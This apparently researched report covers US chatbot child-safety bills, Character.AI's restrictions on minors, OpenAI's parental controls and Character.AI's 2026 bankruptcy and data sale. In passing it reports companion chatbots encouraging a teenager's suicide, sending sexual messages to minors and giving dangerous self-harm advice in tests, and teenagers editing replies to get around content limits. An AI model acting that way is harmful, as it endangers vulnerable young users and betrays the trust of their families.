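| Ages 13 to 17 | No companion chatbots; other chatbots allowed | Chatbots with a parent's consent; family account optional |
| Age checks | Everyone who uses a companion must prove they are an adult | None required; duties apply if the company knows, or circumstances imply, that a user is a minor |
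| Parents' role | None | Set limits on time and memory, turn off rewards and alerts, read all conversations |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of every conversation, for all users | A label that parents can turn on and schedule |
| Penalties | Civil penalties and criminal fines, each up to $250,000 per violation | Civil penalties and damages only |
| Enforcement | US attorney general; state attorneys general can seek court orders | FTC, state attorneys general and private lawsuits |
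| Exemptions | Chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject | Customer-service, business and educational tools; services whose main function is not a chatbot |

The age check matters most to the parents' argument. When Sewell joined Character.AI, a user could get in by typing a birth date. Under the GUARD Act, that would not be enough. A company could accept an identity document, or age information from an already verified bank, phone or app-store account. It would also have to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners proved they were adults. A teenager might still get past the check by borrowing a parent's card or phone.

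Under the CHATBOT Act, a 14-year-old who typed a false birth date might pass as an adult, and his parents would hear nothing. The company would have duties if other evidence made his age clear, such as his mentioning it in a chat, as Garcia's lawyers say Sewell did. But it would have to seek parental consent only before a teenager opened an account, and its duty to close accounts without consent would cover only those that existed when the law took effect. The bill is unclear about what the company must do if it learns a newer user's age later.

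The parents were therefore right that the CHATBOT Act was weak against the way their own children had gained access to chatbots. In other respects, it would give Garcia more than the GUARD Act would. Parents could limit how long a chatbot remembered what their child had told it, which would partly address her complaint about "stored memories". They could also read the chats, although that could endanger a child in an unsafe home. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) also lists among the bill's provisions a National Science Foundation study of how chatbots affect children's mental health, on which research is still scarce.

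The CHATBOT Act would also let individuals sue for their actual losses or up to $5,000 per violation, according to Nhando, while the GUARD Act would create no such right. Garcia and Furniss had made the right to sue one of their main demands, yet they backed the GUARD Act without it. Nhando says only state attorneys general could enforce the GUARD Act, but the bill's text also lets the US attorney general enforce it and seek financial penalties.

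The two bills also treat general-purpose chatbots differently. The original GUARD Act defined a companion by what its maker had designed it to do, so OpenAI could have argued that ChatGPT, which Adam Raine's parents thought of as a study tool, was not one. The new definition depends on how the chatbot behaves. It covers chatbots that simulate an emotional relationship and keep showing affection for the user, or that respond in this way when the user confides feelings. ChatGPT's conversations with Adam, as his father described them, would probably meet this definition.

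The CHATBOT Act would cover ChatGPT whether or not it counts as a companion, because its main function is conversation. The act might not cover a chatbot built into Instagram or Snapchat, although Hawley had raised Meta's chatbot guidelines at the hearing.

The GUARD Act's criminal penalties grew as the offences became narrower. The first version would have fined a company up to $100,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide. The new maximum is $250,000, but the chatbot must solicit, induce or coerce a minor to do it. In a case like Sewell's, a prosecutor would struggle to show that "please do my sweet king" met the new test. The committee also dropped a rule requiring chatbots to repeat every 30 minutes that they are not human.

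Neither bill would require companies to test chatbots for child safety before release, as Nhando notes. That had been among Garcia's most important demands.

### What civil-liberties groups object to

Civil-liberties and privacy groups called the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. They had good grounds, because the original text would have required an account and an age check for almost any chatbot. An adult asking for a recipe might have had to show identification. The Senate Judiciary Committee limited the checks to companion chatbots, which removed much of that problem but did not resolve the central dispute about privacy.

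An adult may want to talk to a companion about an illness, a marriage or their sexuality without having their name tied to the conversation. The bill would forbid companies to sell or share age data and would require them to encrypt it when they send it. But companies could keep the data as long as they reasonably needed to comply with the law, and they would have to recheck users periodically, so they might hold it for years.

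Another difficulty is that if ChatGPT sometimes behaves like a companion under the new definition, OpenAI would have to either check every user's age or prevent ChatGPT from forming companion relationships with users whose age it has not checked. Garcia would presumably welcome the second option, since she wanted less human-like chatbots. EFF and its allies have reason to fear the first, which would bring back age checks for people who use ChatGPT only for tasks such as spreadsheets.

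Companies might also find it hard to tell where an emotional relationship begins. A 17-year-old who practises a difficult conversation with a fictional character could be doing something useful, and the bill makes no exception when a parent consents. A company unsure whether such a use was allowed would probably block it to avoid a $250,000 penalty.

The CHATBOT Act tries to avoid these problems by stating that companies need not verify ages or collect new information about them. EFF's criticism of a House online safety bill suggests that this may not be enough. EFF analyst Joe Mullin argued that if a service can be liable for what it should have known, it will start checking ages to protect itself, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The CHATBOT Act has a similar knowledge standard, though its explicit statement that companies need not verify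 ages would give them a better defence.

### Joining forces over social media

The chatbot parents found allies among families who blame social media for their children's deaths. Those families had already spent years lobbying for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The bill would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it never became law.

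In their April letter, Garcia and the other parents described chatbots and social media as parts of one problem, accusing "Big Tech" of designing "products and platforms to addict, manipulate, exploit, and abuse children and teens." The families blame some of the same companies and make similar arguments about addictive design. They also share supporters in Congress. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal lead the campaign for KOSA and sponsor the GUARD Act.

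The alliance gave Garcia access to a movement with experience and votes, but the two causes differ legally. Section 230 protects social media companies from many claims over what users post, but it is a weaker defence for a chatbot's maker, whose own model writes the replies. Combining them in one bill could therefore delay rules for chatbots while Congress argues about social media posts.

On June 29, 2026, the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. The bill would require parental controls for chatbots and let states keep stricter laws. Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the compromise, called it "a floor, not the ceiling." Shortly before the vote, lawmakers removed a requirement that platforms' safety policies take account of technical feasibility, the qualification Cynthia Montoya had objected to in Colorado.

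But the House left KOSA's duty of care out of its bill, so Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it. Free-speech groups also opposed the bill, but because they thought it went too far. Carolyn Iodice of FIRE said the government may act against people who use a service to cause harm but may not "redesign the architecture" of places where people speak.

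In June the White House was negotiating to block state AI laws in return for passing KOSA, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The deal could have divided the parents, because it could have given families who had campaigned for KOSA their law but might have removed the state protections Garcia had defended since her letter to Moody. Congress had not passed such a deal by the end of November.

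### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The GUARD Act was still waiting for a full Senate vote seven months after the committee advanced it. The CHATBOT Act reached the same stage in August, when the Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, reported that the committee approved KOSA in the same package and that the House and Senate planned to negotiate in the autumn. They had announced no agreement by early December.

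Unanimous committee votes show that few senators want to oppose a child-safety bill, but not which bill they want to pass. In June, two of the CHATBOT Act's sponsors, John Curtis and Adam Schiff, introduced a third option, the SAFE KIDS Act, a broader bill that responds to children's emotional reliance on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Any of these bills not passed by early January will expire with this Congress.

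Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The annual defence bill offered another route for child-safety measures, because Congress nearly always passes it. Senators added a proposal by Hawley and Durbin that would let victims of online sexual abuse sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly helped it happen, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). It is unclear whether the proposal would help a family whose child received sexual messages from a chatbot.

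Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill on November 16 that is closer to what Garcia and Furniss wanted. It would stop companies from using a contract signed in advance to force a case into arbitration when a minor was harmed online. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told their subcommittee the next day that new rights to sue would achieve little if companies could still move the cases into private arbitration, according to Mollenkamp. Durbin retires in January, so Hawley would need a new Democratic partner if he has to reintroduce the bill.

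Garcia does not appear to have made any publicly reported visits to Washington since the April committee vote, though she may have kept lobbying in private. The survivors who testified at the November hearing spoke about sexual exploitation on Roblox.

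## What did the companies change, and did the campaign cause it?

In October 2024 Character.AI responded to Garcia's lawsuit with a pop-up about suicide prevention. Thirteen months later it stopped minors from chatting with its characters at all. Its main announcements came within days of a lawsuit or a new bill, but the company also faced pressure from regulators, journalists and Disney, and it was losing money.

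### Character.AI's first safety features

Character.AI added the first safety features within a day of Garcia's filing. When the software detected words related to suicide or self-harm, it would direct the user to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The company also promised to get better at removing inappropriate content, especially from minors' chats, according to TechRadar. A keyword trigger might have caught Sewell's open mentions of suicide, but probably not his last messages.

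Character.AI announced more features on December 12, 2024, three days after Doe sued in Texas. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that teenagers could no longer edit a character's reply to get around the limits on suggestive content. Some of Sewell's saved chats show signs of such edits. Inquirer's *Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits* (2024) also lists a notice that appears after an hour of use.

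The company promised parental tools for early 2025 that would show how long a child spent on the app and which characters the child talked to most. The tools would not have revealed a conversation about suicide, or helped a parent who, like Garcia, did not know that her child used the app.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that by November 25 it would end "open-ended" chats between its characters and users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that until then the company would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Minors could still read their old conversations and make images, videos and stories with the characters. The company also said it would fund an independent non-profit, the AI Safety Lab.

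The gradual reduction addressed a real danger. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young users might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when they lost access, and asked the state for a public service announcement. Sewell died five days after his parents took his phone, and his mother later interpreted his despair during that time as withdrawal mixed with grief.

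To find minors who had given a false birth date, Character.AI built a model that estimated age partly from the characters a user chose. It combined the model with other information from the site and from outside companies. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the company also planned to use conversations and linked social media accounts. The company used outside age-checking services such as Persona too. If those methods could not settle a user's age, it might ask for a face scan or government ID, according to TechBriefly (2025).

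With a model like this, an adult who likes cartoon characters might have to show ID, while a teenager with adult tastes might pass as an adult. Sewell mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, a series made for adults, so his choice of characters might not have shown that he was a minor. His messages might have, since his mother's lawyers say he had mentioned his age.

Garcia told Bloomberg Government that the company's age check was "meaningless without transparency of how this will be achieved." She had reason to ask for more than the names of the methods, which don't show how many children they miss. She told NBC News that the ban came too late, adding, "Sewell's gone; I can't get him back." Furniss, the Texas mother, also thought it came too late.

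Other campaigners gave the company some credit. The National Parents Union, an advocacy group, called the ban "a good start" but also "the bare minimum" in its *NPU Statement on Character.AI’s Move to Bar Children Under 18* (2025). Jain, Garcia's lawyer, called the ban a good first step, but said it did not change the company's incentives and that adults, whom the ban does not protect, were susceptible to manipulation too.

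Independent tests have mostly examined what the characters write, not how well the age check works. Common Sense Media repeatedly got characters to give advice that could lead to serious harm, including instructions for dangerous activities. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that chatbots on the app encouraged users to starve and injure themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce that behaviour in October 2026. The company had added safeguards by then, including more monitoring of conversations, so the app may have improved. But one reporter's test could easily miss a failure that appears only after weeks of conversation.

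### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

OpenAI's parental controls send alerts only to parents with linked accounts. The company has since added age prediction, which lets ChatGPT apply its restrictions for teenagers even if the user never gave their real age. This partly closes the gap Garcia complained about.

Alerts can fail even when accounts are linked. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result fits Common Sense Media's finding that explicit talk of suicide could fail to trigger an alert.

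The Raine family probably had more direct influence on OpenAI than Garcia did, because they had sued it. Altman made his statement on the morning of the Senate hearing, which suggests that he was responding to it. OpenAI launched the controls less than two weeks later, so it had probably begun work on them before the parents testified.

### Why Character.AI acted

The short gaps in 2024 between the lawsuits and the safety announcements are weaker evidence of causation than they seem. A company is unlikely to design and test a set of safety features in one day, or even three, so Character.AI had probably begun work on some of them before each suit. The lawsuits more plausibly affected the timing of the announcements. The company connected the October features to Sewell's death by linking to them in its message of condolence.

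The company gave more explanation for the 2025 ban but credited no particular parent. It referred to an "evolving landscape around AI and teens" and to questions from regulators, according to MLex (2025). Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, called the ban a "bold step forward" that he hoped would raise standards across the industry. A company defending lawsuits has an interest in describing a change this way, because saying that the suits had forced the change could help the plaintiffs.

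Some of the pressure on the company came from Garcia's work. Hawley had widened his inquiry because of the parents' testimony, and his deadline for documents fell twelve days before the company announced the ban. Padilla had cited Sewell's death in arguing for SB 243, which became law the same month. Doe credited Garcia with her decision to sue, so the "other lawsuits" were also partly a result of the first one.

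These connections show that Garcia influenced lawmakers and at least one other family, but not that the company's directors acted because of that influence. The GUARD Act is even weaker evidence of that. Garcia spoke at its launch the day before the company announced its ban, but the company could hardly have planned a new age check overnight, though it may have known the bill was coming.

Kathleen Farley, an industry lawyer at Chamber of Progress, offered some support for the view that lawsuits mattered. She described the ban as voluntary self-regulation, like film and video-game ratings, but she also told Bloomberg Government that more companies might follow because of government investigations and the public outcry that the litigation had generated.

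Other pressures had less to do with Garcia. The FTC's inquiry of September 2025 covered seven companies, including Character.AI. The agency can use the information it gathers to decide whether to bring a case, but such an inquiry doesn't itself accuse anyone of breaking the law. Journalists had also spent months exposing dangerous characters on the app. KQED attributed the ban to political pressure and news reports about suicidal teenagers, while Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) emphasised lawmakers and lawsuits.

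Disney gave Character.AI a commercial reason to worry about child safety. In 2025 Disney demanded that the company remove all Disney characters, alleging that chatbots on the app were sometimes "sexually exploitive", according to the Kentucky Attorney General. Disney also wanted to protect its copyrights.

State attorneys general had been pressing the company to check users' ages, but some of their best-known actions came too late to explain the ban. Forty-two of them wrote to more than a dozen technology companies in December 2025. Kentucky filed the first state suit over harm from chatbots on January 8, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

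The company may have had financial reasons both for and against banning minors. It paid for the computing power behind each chat, and teenagers may have been less able to pay for subscriptions, so losing them could have saved money. But it had begun selling advertisements in mid-2025, and eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* warned that the ban could make it harder for advertisers to reach young people. The company was also financially weak, so a large verdict in any of the lawsuits could have ruined it.

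The lawsuits as a group very probably contributed to the ban, and Garcia's was the first over a death. Her interviews and lobbying may have added to the pressure, but the evidence that they separately affected the company is mostly their timing. No one can tell whether pressure from the FTC, the press and Disney would have led to the same ban without her.

### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the app if it found no suitable buyer.

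The company's finances suggest that the operational problems came first. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. These figures come from a court declaration by Colin Adams, by then chief executive, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarised.

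Even in its best month, then, the company would have earned only about half of what it typically spent on computing in 2025, before paying staff or lawyers. It told the court that legal costs had contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). Garcia's suit and the ones that followed may have hastened the bankruptcy but were probably not its main cause. Garcia does not appear to have commented publicly on the bankruptcy.

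### The fight over users' chats

The state attorneys general first raised privacy and child safety with the court two days after the bankruptcy filing, and they wanted any sale to address age checks too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had records from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors. The records included chats, location-related data and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

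On November 14 the company chose an opening bid of $10 million in cash from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm incorporated the day before. The proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit what it could do with the data, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026). The company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge made it disclose that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

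The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. They argued that Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data, and that state law barred it from selling sensitive chats or ones that users had written as minors. They asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations. They also argued that the app could not be transferred without the safeguards required by state laws on companion chatbots, such as SB 243. Florida joined the objection although it has no companion chatbot law.

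In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to also pause the sale of the models, because the company might have built them from data it had no right to collect. Garcia's complaint had asked for the deletion of any such models. But the company was losing millions of dollars a month, and a pause would have kept it from paying its creditors.

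Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, which the company announced on December 2. The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims.

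Under the terms, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This is close to the minimum that the attorneys general had demanded, so their objection probably influenced the terms. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said adults' information would move with the app so that they could keep their characters and chat histories.

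The exclusion may not cover everything that users wrote as children. A child who registered with a false birth date may count as an adult in the company's records. Other users have since become adults, including Doe's son, who was 17 when she sued in December 2024. The announcement does not address chats that these users wrote as minors. The attorneys general had specifically asked the court to protect such chats, and regulators were still objecting to the sale after the auction. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8, 2026.
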